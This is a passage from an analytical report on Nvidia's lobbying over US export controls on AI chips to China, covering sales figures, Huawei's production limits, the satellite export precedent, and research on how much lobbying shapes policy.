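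OpenAI publicly disagreed with Nvidia only a month after Nvidia had agreed to guarantee OpenAI's payments for its Ohio data centre site. That weakens the idea that customers stay silent whenever they depend on a supplier, although Nvidia also needs OpenAI to succeed, partly because of those guarantees.

Huang continued to call fears of AI's existential dangers a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*). But Mills reported that at a Korea Society event on 29 September, Huang said competitors such as the United States and China could still collaborate, and called for communication to limit harm from AI. His main disagreement with Altman was over whether developers should slow down.

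If revenue drives Nvidia's position, the company should object less to the capability limits Amodei preferred in November than to the cap on computing he had suggested in September. Equally strong objections to both would suggest that Huang thinks slowing AI is wrong in itself.

#### Where Nvidia put its effort

The revenue explanation also predicts that suppliers will fight hardest against rules that directly reduce chip sales. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led an aggressive campaign for more sales to China and spoke to government officials several times a day, according to sources in CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Huang's opposition to pacing, by contrast, came mostly in interviews and speeches.

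The prediction holds, but this is a weak test of it because export bills were close to becoming law, while the September pacing plan was an essay with no bill attached. Any company would assign more lobbyists to the bills. Huang also spent part of his December 2025 visit to Congress arguing against state AI laws, which mainly burden developers. A fair comparison would need a cap on computing and a testing requirement that are equally likely to pass.

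### How Nvidia's tone changed

In early December 2024, soon after the Biden administration announced new controls on chipmaking equipment, a Wired interviewer asked Huang about their effect on Nvidia. He answered, "Interactions with the administration have been great", and the audience laughed (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*).

About six weeks later the administration published the AI Diffusion rule, and this time Nvidia responded harshly. Ned Finkle, the company's head of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and "sweeping overreach" and said officials had drafted it in secret.

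The two rules would have affected Nvidia very differently. The December controls mainly restricted equipment and memory suppliers, and made it harder for Chinese factories to produce rivals to Nvidia's chips. The January rule would have capped Nvidia's own sales to much of the world, including Switzerland, Poland, Israel and Mexico. It also threatened Nvidia's plans to work with governments in the Middle East. The change in tone therefore fits the revenue explanation, because Nvidia had more to lose from the January rule.

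The change in government might explain the harsh language better than the size of the possible loss does. Finkle published his attack a week before President Biden left office, when the administration had little time left to act against Nvidia. In the same post, he praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to the next one. Attacking Biden was also a way to please the people who would soon decide whether to keep the rule, so this would still be commercial behaviour.

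Nvidia had little experience of fighting in public before then. Goldman cites figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, showing that Nvidia spent $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. If potential losses alone determined how much Nvidia lobbied, it would have started spending heavily in August 2022, when it first needed licences to sell its best chips to China. The delay may be partly because Nvidia usually worked through trade associations and partly because a lobbying operation takes time to build.

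### Why lobby for a market that is closed?

Nvidia kept campaigning for access to China after most of its sales there had disappeared. When it was fighting the GAIN AI Act in late 2025, its sales under the H20 licences had come to only about $60 million. This contradicts the prediction that a supplier will lose interest when its sales disappear, if the prediction refers to current sales.

#### The value of getting back in

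Nvidia could have been lobbying for future sales. A full year of Hopper sales to China at the October quarter's rate would bring in $9.6 billion. That would leave about $4.8 billion in gross profit at Nvidia's usual gross margin and after the 25% import tariff. A $10 million lobbying campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one such year by about 0.2 percentage points. The gain is smaller if the chips sold to China use parts that Nvidia needs for other customers.

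By the autumn, the Trump administration had already approved large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Sales could start again if the Chinese government relented.

Nvidia also had reason to fight a law that would change nothing immediately, because officials can relax a regulation but only Congress can repeal a statute. 3DTested's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* made this point when the GAIN AI Act failed. China's own restrictions made the bill's defeat less valuable to Nvidia, but the company was still better off without a permanent American limit.

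This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Lobbying costs so little compared with the possible profit that hope of future sales can explain almost any campaign. A more useful test would include the political risks. Nvidia's pursuit of China has made it enemies in both parties, who could pass rules that cost it far more than $10 million. If Nvidia continued even when a return to China looked very unlikely, future sales would no longer be a convincing motive.

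#### Huawei and software

Nvidia may also worry that Huawei could use the revenue from customers it gains in China to improve its chips and then sell them in other countries. The research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would reach about 50%, according to Mills. If Huawei's sales abroad eventually cost Nvidia 1% of its total sales, the loss would be about $4.2 billion a year at this year's sales level.

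CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* raises this same concern about American chipmakers' position abroad, and also objects that the bill would restrict older chips that pose no threat to national security. Allen, also at CSIS, argues that sales to China take chips from other buyers, so experts with no chips to sell disagree about the policy too.

Software lock-in could also hurt Nvidia once Chinese developers have moved their programs to Huawei's chips. If one of those developers then releases an open-weight model designed for Huawei's chips, users elsewhere may find the chips more attractive too. A small number of sales in China could therefore protect Nvidia's much larger sales in other countries.

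Nvidia's concerns about Huawei and software are both commercial motives, but neither depends on this year's revenue from China. They could explain why Nvidia kept lobbying while its sales there were close to zero. They are also the reasons Nvidia gives for its policy, so they don't show that the company was hiding its true motive.

#### Sincere belief

Huang may sincerely believe that export controls harm the United States. Nvidia said in January 2025 that the Diffusion rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, and it made a similar argument about later bills while what it stood to lose in China rose and fell. This consistency is some evidence of conviction.

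If Huang believes that controls push China to build its own industry, though, he should also object to controls on chipmaking equipment, which give Chinese companies an even more direct reason to develop their own machines. Yet his public comment on the December 2024 equipment rule was friendly. In September 2026, Nvidia's reported targets in the defence bill were the two measures on AI chips, even though senators had planned to include the MATCH Act's equipment limits in the same package.

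The evidence is only one polite answer on stage and one possibly incomplete account of a lobbying campaign. Still, it fits Nvidia's commercial interests better than a general belief that controls backfire, because limits on equipment hold back Huawei without reducing Nvidia's sales. Nvidia could show that the belief is sincere by campaigning against the MATCH Act, even though the Act would probably help the company.

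## Do chip sales to China keep it dependent or help it build a rival?

Nvidia argues that when the US blocks its sales to China, Chinese companies build and buy Chinese chips instead. Supporters of export controls reply that China will build its own chips anyway, and that American ones would only make Chinese AI better in the meantime. More evidence on this emerged in 2026, when the US government allowed some sales and the Chinese government held most of them back.

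### Two accounts of the same sale

In the suppliers' account, a sale makes China more dependent on American technology:

1. A Chinese developer that has written its software with CUDA orders from Nvidia again, because switching is expensive.
2. Huawei loses the order, and with it both money for its next chip and a customer who would have found the faults in its software.
3. Huawei's chips improve more slowly, so fewer buyers in other countries want them.

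Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* notes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years ago. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) warned that depriving China of American-designed chips would push it to develop its own more effectively.

Supporters of controls expect the same sale to help China catch up:

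1. Chinese developers have less computing power than they want, and Nvidia's chips let them train better models immediately.
2. The Chinese government keeps supporting Huawei and steers buyers towards Chinese chips wherever those are good enough.
3. Once Chinese chips are good enough for everything, developers stop buying from Nvidia, having lost no time while they waited.

Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* compares this strategy to having one's cake and eating it. China's leaders identified chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, long before the US restricted AI chips.

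The effect of Nvidia's sales depends largely on whether they replace sales that a Chinese chipmaker such as Huawei would have made. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power this year and Chinese chipmakers can produce only 40. If Nvidia sells 30, China ends up with 70 units instead of 40, and the Chinese chipmakers still sell everything they make. Now suppose they can produce 90. If buyers prefer Nvidia and it sells 30, the Chinese chipmakers sell 70 instead of 90, while China gains only 10 units of computing power.

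So Nvidia's sales to China mainly relieve a shortage when Chinese factories produce few chips, and mainly take business from Huawei when they produce many. Even during a shortage, though, the sales could lower the prices Huawei can charge and give developers less reason to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips.

### What Nvidia has sold to China

Nvidia's reports and figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, show how quickly the company's Chinese business shrank.

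| Period | Chips Nvidia could sell in China | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 19% of data centre revenue |
| Year to January 2025 | Mainly the H20 | About 13% of all revenue, or $17 billion |
| Quarter to April 2025 | H20, until the licence requirement | $4.6 billion of H20s |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 under licence | About $60 million |
| Quarter to July 2026 | H200 and other Hopper chips under licence | Less than 1% of data centre revenue |
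| Quarter to October 2026 | The same | $2.4 billion, or 2% of all revenue |
| Quarter to January 2027 | The same | None in Nvidia's forecast |

Nvidia's $4.5 billion write-off in 2025 covered only H20 stock and parts it could no longer use, not the lost sales, which were worth more. At its sales rate in the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia would have sold about $18 billion of H20s in a year, equal to 8.5% of its revenue in the year to January 2026.

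Nvidia's annual report shows $60 million in H20 sales after Washington agreed to license the chips again, only about 0.03% of the year's revenue. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) states that Nvidia sold none after that decision, but the annual report is the better source.

#### Where the H200s went

The US government approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, each company could buy up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. When Nvidia published its annual report in early 2026, it had earned nothing from the H200 licences and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

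The first significant deliveries came in the summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by mid-August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). In November about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026).

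The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the chips cost $25,000 each, 600,000 of them would cost $15 billion, while $2.4 billion would buy only 96,000. Nvidia may not yet have recorded many of the sales, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

Colette Kress told investors in November that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but she gave no reason and did not rule out starting again, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

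#### What else Chinese companies buy

Nvidia still has large Chinese customers. Companies based in China or Hong Kong spent $7.9 billion with it in the quarter to July 2026. Hopper shipments to China account for less than $1 billion of that.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that Nvidia can export under the US rules. AsiaOne reported that the orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, which is about twice Nvidia's total Chinese revenue in the year to January 2025. The companies may cancel some orders, get a discount, or fail to bring the cards into China. But the orders are good evidence for the suppliers' claim that chip sales keep China dependent, because three of China's richest technology companies still wanted Nvidia's products after years of restrictions.

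### Why Beijing turns the chips away

The suppliers' argument that chip sales keep China dependent works only if Chinese companies are free to buy the chips, and their government has decided they should not buy many. According to Brookings, Beijing wants a strong domestic chip industry and will accept somewhat weaker AI models for a while to get one.

China did something similar in the early 2000s, when it kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments even though their networks were better than that of the local company, China UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic payment there until 2024. By then UnionPay was as good as its foreign competitors.

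The Chinese government also has reason to distrust the supply of American chips after Washington's reversals on the H20. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 could lose access to it in the same way.

The more believable a US threat to withhold chips is, the more reason Beijing has to avoid depending on American chips. This weakens the argument, made by some supporters of sales, that China's dependence would let the US make such a threat later. The US would probably have to promise a stable supply to make China dependent, and it could not then easily threaten to withhold chips.

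Beijing hasn't banned the H200 completely. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted them to use Chinese chips first for inference, or running finished models. Supporters of controls predict something close to this, with China buying American chips for the work its own chips do badly and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei.

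Beijing's reluctance may have other explanations. In June 2026, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, suggested two to senators: some Chinese officials may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Chinese companies may already get better chips through smuggling, rental and purchases abroad (Feith, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*). If he is right, refusing the H200 doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia.

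Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and AI, so they would prefer not to rely on it for chips. They might buy much more from Nvidia if the Chinese government let them.

### How much can Huawei produce?

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make about 5.9 million. Because the companies' chips differ so much, Epoch converts each total into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. By that measure, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, it would be only 6%.

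Feith cited a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States. The estimates differ partly because Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia alone.

#### Memory is the bottleneck

Epoch reached its estimate by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source, and how many chips that memory would support:

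- 750,000 chips with slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity
- 430,000 older chips with foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled
- 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 chips with newly smuggled memory

Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of processor dies (the silicon that does the calculating) a year for Huawei if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them.

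Selling chips to China may not take much revenue from Huawei. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, according to Tom's Hardware, and a year of Hopper sales at the October quarter's rate would total $9.6 billion. If every H200 replaced a Huawei chip, Huawei would be in serious trouble. But memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get, so Huawei could probably sell its whole output anyway. Extra revenue also can't buy Huawei the lithography machines and foreign memory that export controls keep from it, though it could pay for research into Chinese substitutes.

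Epoch expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, but Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. That year Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and will get about 9 times as much processing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences mean that Huawei would produce about 1% as much processing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese memory.

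#### A small share of Nvidia's output can matter in China

Huawei matters more within China than a comparison with Nvidia's worldwide production suggests. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips amounted to the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's 2026 production would add more than 40% to that total.

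An H200 has faster memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so the 600,000 in Hong Kong would equal two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. If Beijing let them in while Huawei was still selling everything it made, they would mainly relieve China's shortage.

#### Good enough for what?

Sources disagree about how well Huawei's newest chips perform. Tom's Hardware puts the Ascend 950PR between the H100 and H200, while Epoch finds that the same generation has about half the H100's processing power. The comparisons differ partly because AI chips can run faster by using shorter, less precise numbers, and Huawei's chip supports 4-bit numbers while the H100 does not. The two look similar if Huawei's chip runs at 4 bits and the H100 at 8, but the H100 is about twice as fast when both run at 8 bits.

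Epoch assumes that Huawei's 950DT, the version of the chip with the fastest memory, costs $20,000 and that Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two chips can move the same amount of data to and from memory per dollar. Training depends heavily on calculation, while much of the work of running a model depends on moving data. A Chinese company could therefore reasonably use Huawei's chips to run its models and still want Nvidia's to train them.

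Software probably adds to Huawei's disadvantage, because its programming tools are less mature than CUDA and leave more of the chip's computing power unused. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek concluded that Huawei's previous leading chip performed 60% as well as an H100.

DeepSeek has optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips, according to Brookings. A developer that has done this work can keep using both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Selling DeepSeek more of Nvidia's H200s might discourage further investment in Huawei's software, but it wouldn't undo what DeepSeek has already learned.

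### What Chinese developers lack

Feith testified that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as the main constraint on their AI ambitions. The leaders may have said this partly to excuse weaker models or to ask their government for more imports.

High prices for Nvidia servers in China suggest that Huawei's chips are not a good substitute. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was about three times the price a year earlier, even though the H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip. A server with Blackwell chips, which China can't legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan.

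Even critics of the controls accept that they slow China's progress in AI models. Brookings says Chinese models are months behind American ones because China is short of computing power. It argues that the American lead matters less than how widely companies use AI, and that Chinese companies can do well with cheap models that are slightly out of date. That is plausible for a factory or a law firm, but less reassuring to someone worried about cyberattacks or weapons, where a few months' lead could determine whether defenders fix their systems in time.

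#### Did the controls speed up China's chip industry?

The strongest evidence that US export controls pushed China to develop its own chips is Huawei's history. The US began cutting Huawei off from American technology in 2019, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor that SMIC had made in China. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation effort to make China independent of Western chip technology. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards 70% self-sufficiency by 2028.

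Feith answers that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, electric cars and drones without comparable American controls. These cases show that China doesn't need export controls to motivate it to build an industry, but controls could still speed up that work, because buyers who can't get the foreign product will put up with a worse domestic one.

Blocking Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more willing customers, but blocking lithography machines and memory stops Huawei from serving them. SMIC's current process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia's Rubin chips use, and Epoch expects the gap to stay about that size until 2030. Huawei hopes to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip made that way is not due until 2030.

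So the controls may have made China more determined to build its own chips while keeping it from building good ones in large numbers. If the US and its allies stopped restricting chipmaking equipment, the suppliers' argument for selling chips to China would be much stronger, because Huawei could then fill the orders Nvidia lost.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese developers can use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly rent computing power from data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. According to Hendrix, Senator Scott named Thailand as another location at the December hearing.

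Renting computing power to Chinese developers gives chip suppliers most of what they say they want from selling chips to China. The developers keep writing software for CUDA and don't order chips from Huawei, and Nvidia still gets paid. The data centre's owner can also cut off the developers' access. Feith objects that China still gets the computing power and most of the strategic benefit.

Brookings thinks the reported renting is too small to show real dependence on American chips. Nvidia's $7.9 billion of quarterly sales to companies based in China and Hong Kong suggests otherwise, since much of what they bought probably went into data centres in other countries. However, some of these chips may serve customers outside China, such as TikTok's users.

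### American satellites after 1999

Suppliers often point to communications satellites as proof that export controls can damage the industry they cover. In the 1990s American satellites flew on Chinese rockets because the launches were cheap. After several launches failed, two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate, and members of Congress accused them of helping China improve its missiles. Congress then moved commercial satellites onto the list of military goods, effective March 1999. After that, manufacturers needed State Department approval to sell a satellite to customers in friendly countries as well as China, or even to discuss some technical details with them.

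The industry often cited a fall in the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing, from about 83% before the change to about 50% several years later. At least some customers were clearly trying to avoid the American rules, since the French manufacturer Alcatel sold satellites that it advertised as free of American parts and that China could launch.

It is much less clear that the rules caused the whole decline. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s sharply reduced orders, and European manufacturers were merging and had government support. The market was also so small that a few contracts could change the figures. In a year with 20 orders, losing two to Europe would cut the American share by ten percentage points. Other measures, such as revenue or exports, give different results.

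In early 2013 Congress allowed the president to remove most commercial satellites from the military list, but it kept the ban on exporting them to China. It had evidently concluded that the harm came from the burden on sales to other countries.

The satellite comparison supports Nvidia's objections to the AI Diffusion rule better than its case for selling to China. The satellite rules mostly helped European companies, which already made good satellites and could buy the equipment to make more. China's manufacturers won only a handful of foreign orders. Huawei is in a weaker position than Alcatel was because it can't get the chipmaking machines or memory it needs. But a buyer in Brazil or Indonesia who faces a long wait for an American licence might buy from Huawei once it has chips to spare.

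### Findings that would favour each account

For now, the evidence on the H200 favours supporters of export controls. Huawei can't make enough chips, buyers are paying three times last year's price for Nvidia's, and Beijing limits imports to protect Huawei regardless of what Washington allows. The suppliers have a better case on software, and that case could become stronger if Huawei solves its memory problem.

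Beijing could provide a useful test by releasing the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Huawei then cut its prices, postponed new production or had unsold chips, Nvidia's sales would be taking business from Huawei. If Huawei still sold everything, and Chinese developers trained larger models within a few months, Nvidia's sales would mainly have relieved a shortage. Analysts would need to allow for changes in Huawei's memory supply during that period.

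The new American rule on remote access will test the software argument. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and some will probably not get one. If the suppliers are right, developers that lose access to rented Nvidia chips should move their software to Huawei chips faster than developers that never rented any. If they instead use fewer chips, delay their models or look for another way to use Nvidia chips, the controls are slowing them down without helping Huawei much.

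Huawei's exports would also be important evidence. A large order from a cloud company in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would suggest that Huawei had begun to compete outside its protected home market. It would support Nvidia's argument only if it depended on something Huawei had gained by serving Chinese customers Nvidia had lost, such as better software. If Huawei won the order simply because the US had refused the buyer a licence, more H200 sales to China would not have prevented it.

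## Does the suppliers' lobbying change policy?

Suppliers lobby Congress over chip sales, but they don't always get the result they want. In December 2025 Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill, as Nvidia wanted. A year later, negotiators put three other chip bills into the next defence bill, including two that Nvidia and AMD had tried to remove or soften. Nvidia was spending more than $1 million a quarter on lobbying before both decisions, so the amount it spent can't explain the different outcomes.

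### What Nvidia spends

Companies that lobby the US government have to report their spending every quarter. Nvidia had no federal lobbyists in mid-2022, according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* puts Nvidia's 2024 spending at $640,000. Nvidia's lobbying spending rose almost eightfold in 2025, based on figures from the Revolving Door Project, another advocacy group.

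| Period | Nvidia's federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $90,000 |
| 2023 | $500,000 |
| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| January to March 2026 | $1.29 million |
| April to June 2026 | $1.25 million |

Nvidia's lobbying spending began to rise around the time of the AI Diffusion rule. The company spent close to $1 million in the first quarter of 2025, compared with $160,000 on two outside firms a year earlier, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months* (2025). Spending reached $1.9 million in the third quarter, when Congress was considering the GAIN AI Act, and then fell.

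These sums are small for Nvidia, which at its October 2026 pace takes in $4.97 million of revenue in less than six minutes. They are also small for the technology industry. In 2025, Meta spent $26.3 million on lobbying, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $16.6 million and Microsoft $10.1 million, according to Issue One. Anthropic, which supports limits on chip exports, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026. This was more than Nvidia spent, as The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reported.

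Spending rose again that summer. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter, 22% more than in the second. Its figures imply a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million, so POGO seems to count more. It may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which would count some money twice because companies are supposed to include those fees in their own totals.

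Other chip suppliers lobby too. Their main trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, reported spending $1.82 million on lobbying in 2025 and $450,000 from January to March 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project. In the third quarter of 2025, AMD lobbied on the Chip Security Act, limits on American investment abroad and federal subsidies for chip factories, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

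Nvidia (2026) named three bills in its lobbying report for January to March: the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act. All three concern who can get chips or computing power. Nvidia also lobbied on AI in general, but named no bill that would regulate AI developers. This fits the prediction that suppliers will lobby most on rules that reduce chip sales, although lobbyists can discuss a subject without naming a bill.

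Nvidia listed five lobbyists, four of whom had worked in government for one party or the other. One was a White House aide in Trump's first term, and another was legislative director for Michael McCaul, a Republican who chaired the House committee responsible for export controls. They lobbied both chambers of Congress, the Commerce, Treasury, Defense and Energy departments, and several White House offices.

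### Whose $10.5 million?

On 1 December 2026 CBS News reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter is a longtime board member of the Semiconductor Industry Association and helped direct its lobbying. At least part of the money therefore probably came from the association, whose members also include AMD and Intel, rather than from Nvidia itself.

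Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, subtracted what Nvidia and the association each reported for 2025 from the total and could not find the source of the remaining $3.7 million or so. A longer period might explain the gap. The two would have spent about $10.2 million from January 2025 to June 2026 if the association spent as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in the first.

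Nvidia also probably did not spend all the money on lobbying about China. Its lobbyists worked on energy, quantum computing, competition policy and workforce training too, and the company reports a single total for all its lobbying.

### What the filings leave out

Nvidia belongs to four associations that lobby or work with governments, but it doesn't publish how much of its payments to them goes towards lobbying. ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors, published a shareholder proposal for the company to disclose that amount and its lobbying in each state. Intel, Cisco and Qualcomm already report their trade association payments, according to the proposal.

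One of those associations, TechNet, says it worked on 808 state bills in 2025 and that its position prevailed 87% of the time. According to the Revolving Door Project, TechNet has opposed measures including a chatbot safety bill in Wisconsin, a right to sue AI companies in Rhode Island, and restrictions on data centres in Colorado and New Jersey. Nvidia can benefit from this work without being named, but it states in its policy on political activity that belonging to an association does not mean it agrees with the association's positions.

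Executives can also lobby without being listed as lobbyists. The law generally requires a company to name an employee only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time lobbying for it over three months. Huang could phone the president regularly and never appear in a filing. Teter was not among the five people Nvidia listed in early 2026, although CBS's sources said he spoke to officials several times a day. Leaving him out may not have broken any rule, since the law exempts some contacts, such as asking about the progress of an application.

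Huang has had unusually good access to Trump. The Revolving Door Project says that he paid $1 million to have dinner with the president at Mar-a-Lago, travelled with him to the Middle East and Britain, and gave money for the new White House ballroom. Nvidia donated to Trump's inaugural fund. Huang also sits on the president's council of science and technology advisers, where he can discuss AI policy with policymakers.

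Nvidia has also offered Trump something he can present as his own success, by pledging with TSMC to invest $500 billion over four years in building AI servers in the United States. It is hard to know how much of this was pledged to please Trump, because Nvidia needs the servers anyway and might have built many of them there without being asked.

Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes the technology industry's approach as spending record amounts, visiting the White House and flattering the president as often as possible. But access doesn't always get companies the policy they want. NPR reported that the Mar-a-Lago dinner took place in early April 2025, and within days the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China.

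### What research says about lobbying

The largest study of whether the side with more money wins policy fights in Washington is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues. The team identified 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 by asking a sample of lobbyists which issue they had worked on most recently. It then interviewed people on every side, measured each side's resources and followed the issues for up to four years.

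Policy did not change on about 60% of the issues. The side that spent more on lobbying won about as often as it lost, while the side with more senior government officials as allies won nearly four times out of five. This doesn't prove that allies cause victories, because officials may prefer to join a side that already looks likely to win.

The researchers gave two main reasons why money mattered so little: wealthy companies are often on both sides of an issue, and existing policy already reflects earlier fights that wealthy groups won. Stopping a change is also easier than making one, because a bill must get through many stages to become law and can fail at any of them.

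The economist Karam Kang studied energy companies in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She collected energy legislation and lobbying reports from the 2007–2008 Congress and modeled how companies decide how much to spend for or against each policy. She estimated that spending had a real but very small effect on a policy's chance of becoming law. Even so, the average return on the money was over 130%.

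Both results can be true because policies are worth so much to companies. Suppose a bill would cost a company $1 billion, and $1 million of lobbying makes it 0.25 percentage points less likely to pass. The lobbying saves the company $2.5 million on average, yet it would change the outcome of only one such fight in 400. Nvidia's lobbying is therefore good evidence that lobbying is worth the money, but poor evidence that it usually decides what Congress does.

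Other research suggests that companies pay for connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%, though they presumably knew as much about policy as before.

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether campaign donations increase access to congressional officials in an experiment published in 2016. A political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns, but told only some of the offices that the attendees were donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to attend when they knew they would be meeting donors. The experiment did not measure whether donations affect votes.

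This research may understate what Nvidia can achieve. Most of it concerns Congress, where hundreds of people share the decisions. But a few officials decide whether to license a chip for export, and the president can overrule them, so persuading one person can be enough.

### Keeping the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill

The Senate included the GAIN AI Act in its version of the defence bill in October 2025, but the House did not. On 3 December, while Huang was in Washington, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that lawmakers had left the measure out of the compromise text.

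A bill that fails after a supplier lobbies against it might have failed anyway, so the failure does not show that the lobbying worked. Suppose there was an 80% chance that negotiators would drop the measure if Nvidia did nothing, and lobbying raised this to 90%. If they then dropped it, the chance that lobbying had made the difference would be only about one in nine. TechNet's 87% success rate has the same problem. Most state bills never become law, so an association that opposed bills at random would also win most of the time.

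Money doesn't explain the result well either. Microsoft publicly supported the bill, and its total lobbying budget in 2025 was about twice Nvidia's, though spread over many other subjects. Nvidia's side was defending the existing policy and had powerful allies, two advantages that Baumgartner's study suggests are more important than money. The White House also opposed the bill, and within a week Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Republicans who didn't want to obstruct the president had a reason to drop the bill even if no lobbyist had contacted them.

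However, Nvidia may have helped persuade the White House to oppose the bill. If so, Huang's conversations with Trump had more effect than anything he told members of Congress that week. Officials' messages from the autumn of 2025 could show whether the White House had taken that position before Nvidia asked it to. House leaders could say whether they would have accepted the bill if the president had been neutral.

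### The campaign against state AI laws

Chip suppliers had much less to do with the push for preemption, in which federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject. In the first half of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the largest technology companies strongly supported the ban. Eight technology companies spent $36 million on lobbying during those six months, including about $1.6 million by Nvidia, according to *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

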